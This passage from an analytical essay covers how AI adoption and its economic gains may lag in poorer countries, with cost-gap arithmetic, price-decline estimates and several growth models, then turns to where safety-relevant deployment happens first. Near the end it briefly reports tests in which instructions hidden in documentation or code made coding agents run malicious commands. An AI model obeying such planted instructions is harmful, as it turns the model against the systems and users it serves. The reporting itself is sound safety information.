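Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that nearly a year after the release of "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI's GPT-5 started choosing the model automatically. The example shows both that people can be slow to adopt a better tool and that a change to the product can solve much of that problem almost at once.

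Deena Mousa, in the blog Under Development, argues that mobile money spread in poorer countries because it suited what people already had and removed the constraint that was holding them back, and that AI mostly does neither. In a 2024 survey of doctors in Bangladesh, only 5% kept patient records digitally. About 57% of workers in low-income countries are in agriculture, compared with 3% in high-income ones, so there is less office work for AI to speed up. Finding a tumour earlier also does little for a patient who can't get chemotherapy.

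One reply is that a useful enough technology will attract investment in whatever it needs. Mousa answers that electricity has been useful for 140 years and about 600 million Africans still don't have it. India's monsoon forecasts, which reached farmers by text message, are a stronger objection, but few services are that simple to deliver.

### The case that AI is different

AI reaches people over networks that already exist, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and perhaps a generator to use electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and Bengio and colleagues say AI has spread faster than the personal computer did.

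Those who expect slow change don't dispute this, but they reply that opening a chatbot is the easy part, and that regulation, liability and reorganisation come afterwards. Their opponents point out that electricity also took decades to raise productivity, so weak early results don't show that AI will have small effects. That is a fair point, but the comparison also suggests that large effects may come slowly.

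AI could also supply skills that poorer countries lack. Björkegren notes in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* that skilled knowledge workers, such as managers, technicians and professionals, make up less than 10% of workers in low- and middle-income countries and 41% in high-income ones. Kenya, for example, has two doctors per 10,000 people, compared with 37 in the United States. Firms in rich countries are using AI to assist people they already employ. In countries with few skilled workers, AI that only assists them will do little, but AI that did a whole job could be worth more than it is in a rich country.

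Björkegren is cautious about his own argument. Even automated systems will probably need experts to oversee them, and millions of data scientists working for small farms would probably achieve little, because farmers' main problems aren't ones that data scientists can solve. AI also can't easily act in a market or clinic that keeps no digital records.

Resistance to AI may also be weaker in poorer countries. People there worry less about losing their jobs to it, and fewer laws protect licensed professions. In New York, by contrast, a bill would stop chatbots from giving advice that normally requires a licence. But having fewer such laws could leave patients in poorer countries with nowhere to complain when a medical chatbot makes a mistake.

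Finally, AI might speed up its own adoption. An agent could copy paper records into a database or connect a firm's accounts to its stock system, work that has often delayed new software. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, in a 2026 model of how AI will affect poorer economies, gives the example of a Nigerian chemical plant that can't find enough engineers and asks an AI system instead. The model's author hopes for such effects but doubts they will outweigh expensive machinery, low wages and missing infrastructure.

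The two sides rely largely on evidence about different dates. Past lags are a poor guide to when people in a country will first use AI, because that now takes months. They seem a better guide to when output will change, because reorganising a firm still takes willing managers. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI agents can do enough of the reorganising themselves. If badly run firms began to gain as much from agents as well-run firms do, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. A new benchmark record would not be, because they already expect capabilities to improve rapidly.

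### A rule for the cost gap

Coefficient Giving's model includes a simple way to turn a difference in costs into a delay. A firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes cheaper than a person. In a country with low wages or expensive machines, that happens later. If the cost of the machine falls at a steady rate, the extra wait is

$$D = h \log_2 k$$

where $h$ is the time the cost takes to halve and $k$ is the country's cost disadvantage. A disadvantage of 10 means that machines are ten times as expensive relative to workers as they are in the leading country. Each halving of the cost removes a factor of two, so removing a factor of ten takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 halvings.

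For machinery whose cost halves every three years, the delay is 3 × 3.32, or about 10 years.

The fastest of the main estimates for AI comes from Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (Epoch AI, 2026). Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that the price fell 13-fold a year. The price therefore halves every 12 ÷ $\log_2 13$ ≈ 3.2 months, and the delay is 3.2 × 3.32 ≈ 11 months.

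Because the rule uses the logarithm of the wage ratio, the delay grows much more slowly than the ratio itself. In an example from the model, a worker costs $65,000 a year in Seattle and $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, a ratio of 32.5. For equally expensive machines, the delay is about 15 years for machinery but only 16 months for AI.

Coefficient Giving's central estimate of the lag is ten years. It reached that estimate mainly because of historical evidence on adoption and because it expects most automation to need robots and other expensive equipment. The 11-month figure can apply only to work that software does from start to finish.

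### How fast AI prices are falling

Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. In under 18 months, the cost fell to 0.04 cents. They estimate that the price of AI has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, and 54 times as fast as that of electricity in the century to 1973.

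Other researchers find slower price declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year, or by 80–90%. Zhang, Zhang and Xu's *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 70% a year in data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compares posted prices with a capability scale based on benchmark scores and finds a fall of about 40% a year.

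| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Time to halve | Delay for a tenfold disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | 13-fold | 3.2 months | 11 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 months | 12 to 17 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | 70% | 7 months | 23 months |
| Zhu | 40% | 16 months | 4.5 years |
| Machinery in Coefficient Giving's example | 21% | 3 years | 10 years |

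Zhu's estimate is so imprecise that the delay could be anywhere from 2.6 to 21 years. Roodman and Zhu disagree mostly because they measured different things. Roodman tracked the cheapest model that reached a given score, while Zhu measured the price per unit of text across the whole range of models on sale. A small firm with little money would probably look for the cheapest adequate model, so Roodman's measure seems closer to its choice. However, benchmark questions have known answers, and real work often needs several attempts and someone to check the result. Zhu's data did not show that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task fell, but they were too limited to rule it out.

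Prices also fall more slowly as a capability gets older. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 75-fold a year when models first reached a given score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The delay for a tenfold disadvantage would be about 6 months at the first rate and 18 months at the second.

Nearly all of the decline comes from new models, so a firm has to keep switching models to benefit. In Zhu's data, the posted price of a model already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. At that rate, a tenfold disadvantage would take 33 years to disappear. Zhang and colleagues expect large organisations to switch more slowly than the developers on OpenRouter, because they have tested a particular model and connected it to their own systems.

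### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the cost of using AI as a single price that keeps falling, but much of that cost is for things other than the model. Suppose a task costs $10 when a person does it in a rich country and $1 in a poor one, and that AI has just become competitive in the rich country at $10. If the whole $10 is the price of the model, AI becomes competitive in the poor country 11 months later. But if $2 of it pays for equipment, integration and checking, and those costs never fall, AI will never be cheaper than a person there. If local staff can do that part for 50 cents, the model's price has to fall from $8 to 50 cents, which takes about 13 months.

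Several other omissions also make the real delay longer:

- The rule assumes that AI works equally well everywhere, including in local languages and with paper records.
- It gives the date when using AI becomes worthwhile, and firms can take years to act on that.
- Coefficient Giving's model leaves out the difference in the mix of tasks between rich and poor economies.
- Computing power may be scarce. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and buyers in poor countries may be the first to be priced out.

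Of the omitted factors, quality is the one that could shorten the delay. Where no doctor or engineer is available at any wage, AI doesn't have to be cheaper than a person to be worth using.

### The delay before anyone can download it

A developer may also refuse to sell a capability in some countries, or not release it at all. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long such a refusal matters. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. The gap briefly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open model of any size was about three months behind the best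 publicly available closed model in December 2026.

These figures come from benchmarks, so the delay in real work could be longer. Few people in low-income countries own a computer with a suitable graphics card, and many would have to pay a company to run the model for them. Even so, three months to a year is short compared with most of the other delays.

### One forecast, as an illustration

The forecast below follows an AI agent that does a day's software work. The milestone is the end of 2026, when the best agents could often, but not reliably, finish tasks that long. "Firms" means formal firms with at least five workers, as in the World Bank's surveys. A visible effect on output means clearly faster productivity growth in the industries that rely most on software. The ranges are judgements based on precedents and have no statistical meaning.

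| Country | Stage | Time after the milestone | Date | Precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | First availability | Almost none | End of 2026 | ChatGPT, which needed only a web browser |
| High-income | 10% of firms | 1 to 3 years | 2027–29 | American firms' use of agents; European Union firms' use of AI since 2021 |
| High-income | Visible effect on output | 3 to 25 years | 2029–51 | European industries since 2022; electric motors in American factories |
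| Middle-income | First availability | 0 to 5 months | By mid-2027 | Developing countries' lag in early use of ChatGPT |
| Middle-income | 10% of firms | 2.5 to 6.5 years | 2029–33 | The Global South's lag behind the United States in AI use |
| Middle-income | Visible effect on output | 4.5 to 35 years | 2031–61 | The same lag in AI use; factories plus Coefficient Giving's ten years |
| Low-income | First availability | 0 to 12 months | By the end of 2027 | Open models on consumer hardware |
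| Low-income | 10% of firms | 7 to 20 years | 2033–46 | M-Pesa; computers and the internet |
| Low-income | Visible effect on output | 10 years or more | 2036 or later, perhaps never | M-Pesa plus European industries; electricity |

In the high-income country, one year is plausible because 24% of American firms already used agents or automated processes in 2026, and many could upgrade what they had. Three years is roughly how long it took for the share of European Union firms using AI to rise by ten percentage points after 2021.

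The range for output is wide because the precedents run from about three years for European industries, where AI may not have been the cause, to about 25 years for American factories. The lower half seems more likely for software, since a software company can change how it works without constructing a new building.

The forecast dates adoption in the middle-income country by adding the Global South's usage lag, roughly 1.5 to 3.5 years, to the high-income dates. These dates may be too late, because 10% of firms in the World Bank's six developing countries already used agents or automated processes in 2026. Poorer countries are also likely to start with software. Anthropic (2025) found that people in countries with low adoption devoted a larger share of their Claude use to coding and, for similar tasks, were more likely to delegate the whole job. Use per head in these countries was still very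 low. In Nigeria it was about a fifth of the world average, compared with over four times the average in Singapore.

In low- and middle-income countries, companies with foreign partners will probably be among the first to adopt AI. Andersson Lipcsey (2024), in *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries*, describes three routes by which AI reaches these countries: trade in goods and services, joint research, and direct exchanges between firms. He expects direct exchanges to be the fastest. An Indian outsourcing company whose American customers use coding agents has a strong reason to adopt them too.

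The low-income dates are the least certain. M-Pesa built a network of 110,000 agents within seven years of its launch, but under unusually favourable conditions. The upper figure of 20 years is the World Bank's estimate for computers and the internet. Even 10% of formal firms would employ only a small part of the workforce, and many of them have no programmers to work with an AI agent.

A low-income country could benefit from the agent long before its own firms use it. If programmers in Nairobi or Bangalore use agents to build a cheaper payment app, shopkeepers in Malawi can use the app without knowing how it was made. A survey of Malawian firms would miss this benefit, and so would a forecast based on local adoption.

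### A frontier that keeps moving

A forecast for one capability can be right even as the gap between the best AI and the AI people use keeps growing. By the time 10% of firms in a middle-income country use the software agent, the leading systems will probably be able to do much more than a day's work.

*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) gives an equation for a country that imports AI instead of developing its own:

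$$\dot{A} = \rho\,T\,(\tilde{A} - A)$$

Here $A$ is the effectiveness of the AI in use, $\tilde{A}$ is the frontier, $\rho$ is the speed of diffusion and $T$ measures how open the country is and how well it can absorb new technology. The country closes a fixed share of the gap over any short period. If the frontier advances by $g$ a year, the gap eventually settles at $g/(\rho T)$.

Faster progress therefore widens the gap even if the speed of adoption stays the same. Epoch AI's capability index shows the frontier advancing by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In an invented example where $\rho T$ is 0.5 a year, the gap settles at 12 points when the frontier advances by 6 points a year. If progress then rises to 14 points a year, the gap grows to about 18 points after one year and 22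 after two, and eventually reaches 28. The country ends up two years behind the frontier in both cases, but the frontier now advances more than twice as far in two years. If adoption also became 50% faster, the gap would still grow to about 19 points.

Developers also withdraw old models, which makes slow adoption harder. Zhang and colleagues found that developers stop serving a version after about 16 months. A hospital that waits for trial results, then negotiates a contract and trains its staff, could find that the tested model is no longer for sale. An open-weight model avoids this problem because the hospital can keep its own copy.

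The gap matters less for tasks that older models already do well. On OpenRouter, a leading model typically lost half its share of programming use in nine weeks, but its share of translation did not decline. Last year's model may be good enough for a clinic that needs leaflets in Swahili, but probably not for a software company competing for foreign customers.

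## Models of what a lag does to incomes

If AI makes rich economies grow much faster, being ten years behind will cost poorer countries more than it used to. Suppose two countries follow the same path of income, one of them $D$ years later than the other. If income grows at a rate $g$ a year, the leader's income divided by the follower's is

$$\text{ratio} = (1+g)^D$$

With a ten-year lag, the ratio is 1.22 at 2% growth and about 2.6 at 10% growth.

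In an invented example, the leader has an income of 100 and the follower has 82, and both grow at 2% a year. The leader's growth then jumps to 10%, and the follower's does the same ten years later. The ratio of the leader's income to the follower's rises from 1.22 to 1.78 five years after the leader's jump and to 2.6 after ten, and then stays there. The follower never gets poorer and is always exactly ten years behind, but it ends up with 39% of the leader's income instead of 82%.

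### The Coefficient Giving model

Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants to speed up growth in poorer countries, applied this arithmetic to AI. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) presents the results, and *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) gives the equations.

The model treats the economy as a long list of necessary tasks, each done by either machines or people. Total output is

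$$Y = \left(\frac{K}{f}\right)^{f}\left(\frac{AL}{1-f}\right)^{1-f}$$

Here $K$ is the stock of machines, $L$ is the number of workers, $A$ is their productivity and $f$ is the share of tasks that machines do.

Growth speeds up as $f$ rises because a country can add machines much faster than it can add workers. If machines do 40% of tasks, doubling the stock of machines raises output by 32%. If they do 90%, doubling the stock raises output by 87%. Once machines do everything, doubling the stock doubles output, and the economy can keep expanding without running short of workers.

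The rest of the model has three steps.

1. In the leading economies, machines take over the tasks that people do now, along an S-curve lasting $T$ years. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the share they have taken over by year $t$ is

$$u(t) = \frac{\sigma(6t/T-3)-\sigma(-3)}{\sigma(3)-\sigma(-3)}$$

2. Growth rises with that share, from $g_0$ at the start to $g_{full}$ under full automation. With $\delta$ as the rate at which machines wear out, growth $g$ follows from

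$$g+\delta = (g_0+\delta)^{1-u}\,(g_{full}+\delta)^{u}$$

3. Poorer economies go through the same change $D$ years later and get the same boost to growth.

The central values are a 15-year transition, a ten-year lag and 18% growth under full automation. Before AI has any effect, rich economies grow at 2% a year and poorer ones at 2.5%, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The equations give the following path.

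| Year | Human tasks taken over in rich economies | Growth in rich economies | Growth in poorer economies | Poorer economies' income without a lag, divided by their income with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 24% | 4.4% | 2.5% | 1.04 |
| 10 | 76% | 12.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 100% | 18.0% | 4.9% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 100% | 18.0% | 12.7% | 4.4 |
| 25 | 100% | 18.0% | 18.5% | 4.95 |

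By year 25, average income in poorer countries is about a fifth of what it would have been with no lag. It rises from $4,200 to roughly $22,000 with the lag, or $108,000 without it, so these countries get much richer in both hypothetical scenarios.

The gap between rich and poor countries also widens, by a factor of about 4.4. Coefficient Giving notes that Britain's income per head rose from about 5 times Mali's in 1800 to about 25 times today. In the model, the gap widens almost as much in 25 years.

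Latham-Proença values each year of faster adoption at about $42.6 trillion, more than a third of the world's annual output. The technical note doesn't list this figure, but its equations give about the same amount for cutting the lag from ten years to nine. About three-quarters of that amount comes from the last five of the 25 years, so it depends heavily on growth staying very high. The whole ten-year lag costs about $1.25 quadrillion. That averages about $125 trillion per year of lag, nearly three times the $42.6 trillion figure, because each year cut from a short lag is worth more than a year cut from a long one.

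### What happens after year 25

The size of the gap depends only on the boost that the leaders have had in the last $D$ years. If $b$ is AI's addition to growth, $y_0$ is income without a lag and $y_D$ is income with one,

$$\ln\frac{y_0(t)}{y_D(t)} = \int_{t-D}^{t} b(s)\,ds$$

If the boost stays at 16 percentage points, the ratio stays at $e^{0.16 \times 10}$, or 4.95. If the boost is temporary, the gap eventually closes, because the followers still get their boost after the leaders' has ended. If the boost keeps growing, so does the gap.

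Latham-Proença also considers a future in which poorer countries outgrow rich ones and catch up. That would require growth to come mainly from ideas, which anyone can copy, rather than from machines, which someone has to buy and ship. According to one part of the post, the gap opens over 15 years, but in the technical note it takes 25 years, the length of the transition plus the lag.

### Where the central values come from

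The 18% comes from a scenario for full automation that the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published in 2024. It is an assumption about a hypothetical economy, and Latham-Proença doesn't present it as a forecast. Under full automation, growth equals the share of output that people invest, multiplied by the yearly output per dollar of machines, minus wear. Korinek and Suh's numbers are

$$0.56 \times 0.50 - 0.10 = 0.18$$

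An investment share of 56% is about twice what most countries invest today. If people invested 25% of output and nothing else changed, growth would be only 2.5%. Korinek and Suh have a reason for the high share, since people would earn far more from investing if machines no longer needed workers. But the 18% growth rate then depends on how much people choose to save as well as on what AI can do.

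Latham-Proença's ten-year lag has more evidence behind it. It starts with a gap of six to eight years in the arrival of the internet, computers and mobile phones, based on Comin and Mestieri's estimates, and adds a few years because poorer countries use new technologies less. The arrival gap may be too short, since those estimates miss many late adopters.

The 15-year transition is a judgement. Latham-Proença allows a few years for software and AI research and roughly another decade for power stations, factories, regulation and reorganisation.

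In the model, the lag and the length of the transition also both depend on how quickly the cost of automation falls. If it fell twice as fast, the transition would take 7.5 years and the lag would be five years, so the ratio would settle at 2.2 instead of 4.95. Anyone who expects an extremely fast transition therefore needs a separate reason to expect a long lag, such as a shortage of machines in which poorer countries are supplied last.

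### Objections and replies

The central scenario requires robots that can do nearly all economically important physical work, from cooking to construction, almost as well as people. Latham-Proença concedes that the argument matters much less if they can't, because growth would level off early and poorer countries could use their many young workers to make physical goods for export. If machines took over only half of human tasks, growth in rich economies would peak at 7.7% and the income ratio would settle at about 1.8. Some tasks, such as teaching yoga, may also stay with people because customers prefer a human.

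Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, thinks the model is too optimistic about poorer countries. He points out that many followers never finished adopting earlier technologies such as electricity. The few countries that caught up used low wages to break into export industries and reinvested what they earned. AI could close off that route by automating the low-wage work.

Latham-Proença accepts that a fixed lag is probably too optimistic. Some countries may end up with less automation or slower growth, which would strengthen the case for helping them adopt AI sooner. If poorer countries stopped at 75% automation while rich ones reached 100%, automation would add about 10 percentage points to their growth instead of 16. The ratio of rich to poor countries' incomes would then keep growing instead of settling, doubling about every 12 years for as long as the difference lasted.

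Trade could help, because fast-growing rich economies would buy more from other countries. Latham-Proença expects this mostly to benefit exporters of minerals and energy, and countries that attract tourists. Clothing factories would have no obvious reason to move to Ethiopia if robots can sew. The model leaves out trade, migration and foreign investment, so this is an argument about their likely effects rather than a result of the model.

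Rich countries might also regulate AI heavily, which would give poorer ones a chance to move first. Latham-Proença doubts this would be enough, because competition between the United States, China and Europe discourages strict rules. If rich democracies did hold back, the Gulf states or Russia would be better placed to benefit than the poorest countries.

Most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to yearly growth. Even in the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario of rapid AI progress, AI experts forecast growth of only about 5% in 2050. Latham-Proença replies that these forecasts don't assume full automation, and that people who expected powerful AI have a better record over the past five years than sceptics. That record is mostly about what AI can do, and is much weaker evidence about growth, which also lagged behind the technology when electric motors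 were introduced.

### The IMF: smaller gains, not later ones

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, used a model of the world economy from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It has no lag in years. AI starts raising productivity everywhere at once, and over the next ten years poorer countries gain less from it. The gain in region $i$ is

$$\text{gain}_i = \frac{P_i E_i}{P_b E_b} \times A_i \times \text{gain}_b$$

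where $b$ is a benchmark country, $E$ is the exposure of its jobs to AI and $A$ is its access to AI technology. $P$ is an index of preparedness based on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The United States scores 0.77 on it and low-income countries average 0.35.

| Rise in GDP after ten years | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
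| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Other emerging economies | 3.0 to 3.2% | 1.0 to 1.1% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

American GDP rises twice as much as that of low-income countries, but the effect on relative incomes is small. In the high case, the ratio of American to low-income GDP grows by about 2.6% in a decade.

The formula implies that productivity in low-income countries should rise about a quarter as much as in the United States. But their GDP rises half as much as US GDP, presumably because they also gain through trade and investment.

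All these figures assume that every country has full access to AI. In another scenario, Cerutti and colleagues halved the productivity gains in low-income and emerging economies other than China, to represent export restrictions and shortages of advanced chips. The American gain was then more than three times that of low-income countries.

### The OECD: little adoption within ten years

*AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025), a mainly qualitative OECD paper, treats the gain from AI as depending on the share of the economy that adopts it, the share of tasks it can help with, and the improvement in each task. For the United States, it cites scenarios in which adoption over ten years reaches 23% if it follows the path of electricity, 40% if it follows computers and the internet, or 60% if it follows mobile phones.

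Chaar and colleagues don't give a matching adoption rate for low-income countries. The nearest figure comes from related OECD work on member countries and other large economies. It estimates that AI will add only 0.05 to 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next ten years in the economies with the fewest complements to AI, because few firms there will reorganise around it in that time. If the United States gained one percentage point a year, an optimistic estimate that Chaar and colleagues cite, the resulting productivity gap would be about 7 to 10% after ten years.

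Low-income countries could do worse than that. Chaar and colleagues estimate that having fewer knowledge-intensive services would by itself cut the gains by about 40% in low-income countries and 25% in lower-middle-income ones. They also note that almost all chatbot users have some formal schooling, while 59% of people in low-income countries have none. Poorer countries do have younger workers, who adopt new technology more readily, but this would raise adoption by only 5 to 10%, so a rate of 10% would become at most 11%.

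### The World Bank: a wider gap in use

The scenarios in the World Bank's 2026 report cover AI use but not incomes. In the baseline, use follows a curve like the internet's, reaching 95% of people in high-income countries and 75% in low- and middle-income countries by 2055. The gap between the two groups widens from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035, even though use in poorer countries rises more than tenfold. In a more hopeful scenario, which the World Bank thinks is unlikely, both groups reach 95% by 2055.

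The World Bank concludes that adoption will matter more than technical progress. Rapid adoption would multiply use in poorer countries by nearly 20 by 2035, while rapid progress in AI, including robots, would multiply the share of jobs exposed to it by only four. This comparison is less convincing than it looks because exposure starts much higher than use and has less room to multiply. If a fourfold rise takes exposure to just over half of jobs, it starts at about an eighth and can rise at most about eightfold.

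The World Bank's estimates give a better reason to focus on adoption. The Bank attributes two-thirds of the gap in expected productivity gains between high-income and other countries to the other countries' lower adoption of AI, and one-third to their lower exposure to it.

Forecasts by firms in poorer countries are more optimistic than those from any of these models. In the World Bank's surveys, firms in six developing countries expected AI to raise their productivity by an average of 21% within three years if it develops quickly, compared with 8% for American firms. If it develops slowly, firms in the developing countries expected 2% and American firms 3%. These are guesses by formal firms, many of which have little experience with AI.

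The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, has warned that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries (Axios, *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity*, 2026). The Bank for International Settlements working paper *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* finds that advanced economies are likely to gain more in the short run.

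### Growth matters more than the lag

These models agree that poorer countries will gain less from AI or gain later, but they disagree enormously about how much this matters.

| Model | Adoption in poorer countries | AI's effect in rich countries | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latham-Proença | The same as in rich countries, ten years later | Up to 16 points of extra growth a year | Income about 80% lower than with no lag, by year 25 |
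| Cerutti and colleagues | Starts at once, with smaller gains | GDP 1.8 to 5.4% higher in the United States after ten years | About 1 to 3% after ten years |
| Chaar and colleagues | Little reorganisation within ten years | Up to about 1 point a year in the academic estimates they cite | No single estimate; perhaps 7 to 10% after ten years |
| World Bank | 75% of people by 2055, compared with 95% | Not estimated in these scenarios | 46 points in use by 2035; no income estimate |

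The models disagree mainly about the size of the growth boost, which matters far more than whether poorer countries adopt late or adopt less. Swapping the assumptions shows this. If low-income countries got nothing from AI for ten years in the IMF's high case, the United States would still pull ahead by only 5.4%. If poorer countries in Latham-Proença's model had no lag but got only half the boost to growth, roughly the IMF's ratio, their income after 25 years would still be 3.7 times lower than with the full boost.

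The ratios below use Latham-Proença's formula and show where each combination would eventually settle.

| Growth in rich economies with AI | 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, in line with mainstream estimates | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 5%, as in the AI experts' forecast for 2050 | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.82 |
| 7.7%, with half of human tasks automated | 1.33 | 1.77 | 3.1 |
| 18%, with full automation | 2.2 | 4.95 | 24.5 |

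At 2.5% growth, even a 20-year lag reduces incomes by less than a bad recession does in many countries. At 5%, the lag is already a serious problem, so the case for speeding up adoption doesn't depend on 18% growth.

Growth forecasts differ so much largely because of weak links, the tasks that AI can't do and that hold back everything else. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, discusses a paper by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which weak links limit the gain in output to about 4% by 2040. In Latham-Proença's model, the effect of weak links is fairly mild. With 90% of tasks automated, ten times as many machines would still raise output almost eightfold. Output would rise much less if the remaining tasks were harder to work around.

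Weak links matter less if hardly any are left. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports simulations that produce explosive growth around the point where AI can do every economically valuable task, even after allowing for cautious investors and workers who can't change jobs.

Jones doesn't rule out large effects. He co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, Anthropic Institute, 2026), which sets out modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for 2026 to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly GDP growth by 2030.

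## Where safety-relevant deployment comes first

Deployment is safety-relevant when AI could cause severe harm or first show dangerous behaviour. Such deployment can begin with a single army, hospital or software company, long before enough people use AI to change a country's income. A chatbot that tells nurses what dose to give qualifies, unlike one that suggests recipes. An agent that can change a power station's software also qualifies, even if it has never made a mistake.

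Rich countries lead in the uses of AI that need the most money and computing power, such as AI research. They don't clearly lead in using it for public services. AI can also harm people in countries where hardly anyone uses it.

### Three places that are easy to confuse

An AI system can be built in one country, used in another and cause harm in a third.

| Example | Built and run | Used | Where harm could fall |
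|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents doing research at an AI company | Mostly the United States and China | The same companies | Anywhere, if people lose control of a dangerous system |
| Penda's tool for checking diagnoses | American model, Kenyan tool | Kenyan clinics | Kenya |
| Maven, a military targeting system | United States | American forces | Iran, in the 2026 war |
| A scam in Swahili aimed at mobile money customers | Wherever the scammer's chatbot runs | Wherever the scammer is | East Africa |

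The people who can prevent harm differ from place to place. Usually only the company that builds a system can retrain it, while the people using it can check its answers or switch it off. Someone it harms may be unable to do any of these things, and may not know that AI was involved.

Measures of AI use, like Microsoft's, cover only one of these places. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), the United Arab Emirates had the highest share of users in early 2026, at 70.1%, and the United States ranked 21st. A ranking by where companies build and run AI would be very different.

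### Who has the computing power

In 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15% (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The United Nations General Assembly established the panel of 40 experts to assess the science.

| 2025 | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
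| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Share of world population | about 4% | about 17% | about 79% |

The estimate leaves out undisclosed clusters, which might matter most for China and for military computing. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) similarly finds that the two countries host 86% of data-centre capacity, although data centres also do plenty of work unrelated to AI. The American share has probably not fallen much since. The UN panel expects five large American companies to invest about $770 billion in 2026, roughly five times the 2023 figure, though some of that will pay for data centres abroad.

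AI use is far less concentrated than computing power. The United States has about 220 million people of working age. If a third of them use AI, those users make up about 7% of the world's roughly one billion users. Computing power is an imperfect guide to who builds good models, since China produced about a third of the notable ones with 15% of the computing power.

### AI research inside the leading companies

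AI companies can use a new model themselves before they sell it, so some of the earliest safety-relevant deployment happens inside those companies. By mid-2026, developers were reportedly generating 75% of their new code with AI, according to the UN panel.

OpenAI published more detailed figures in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

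The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, more than twice the *yearly* income per head below which a country counts as low-income. Even if prices fall quickly, research on this scale will start where companies have a lot of money.

Another November report suggests that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

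Faster research is a safety problem partly because it leaves less time to test each model. The UN panel also warns that a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI could make it harder for people to stay in control. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shares some of these worries and wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to introduce mandatory safety rules.

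Outsiders have trouble checking what the companies say about these risks. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Its staff survey had a small sample and questions that weren't detailed enough. In an updated review, METR noted that the report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR saw more evidence for its November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

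These reports cover two American companies. They provide no evidence about how much Chinese companies use AI in their own research, and China is the only other country with a comparable number of leading models.

### Agents in software and finance

American firms also use agents for ordinary work much more than firms in the World Bank's six developing countries do. Software is the clearest case where harm can spread, because a flaw that an agent introduces into a popular program reaches everyone who installs it.

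Attackers can also target agents, which gives them a new way into any company systems the agents can access. The UN panel cites tests in which attackers hid instructions in documentation or code that widely used coding agents would read. The agents ran malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. That was the highest rate in the tests, so the typical risk is probably lower.

There is much less evidence about agents that trade or move money. The panel says secure, shared payment protocols for agents still need to be developed, which suggests that this use is at an early stage. But simpler AI already makes financial decisions in poorer countries. Safaricom's system for deciding who can borrow through M-Pesa affects people who may never have used a chatbot.

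### Military targeting

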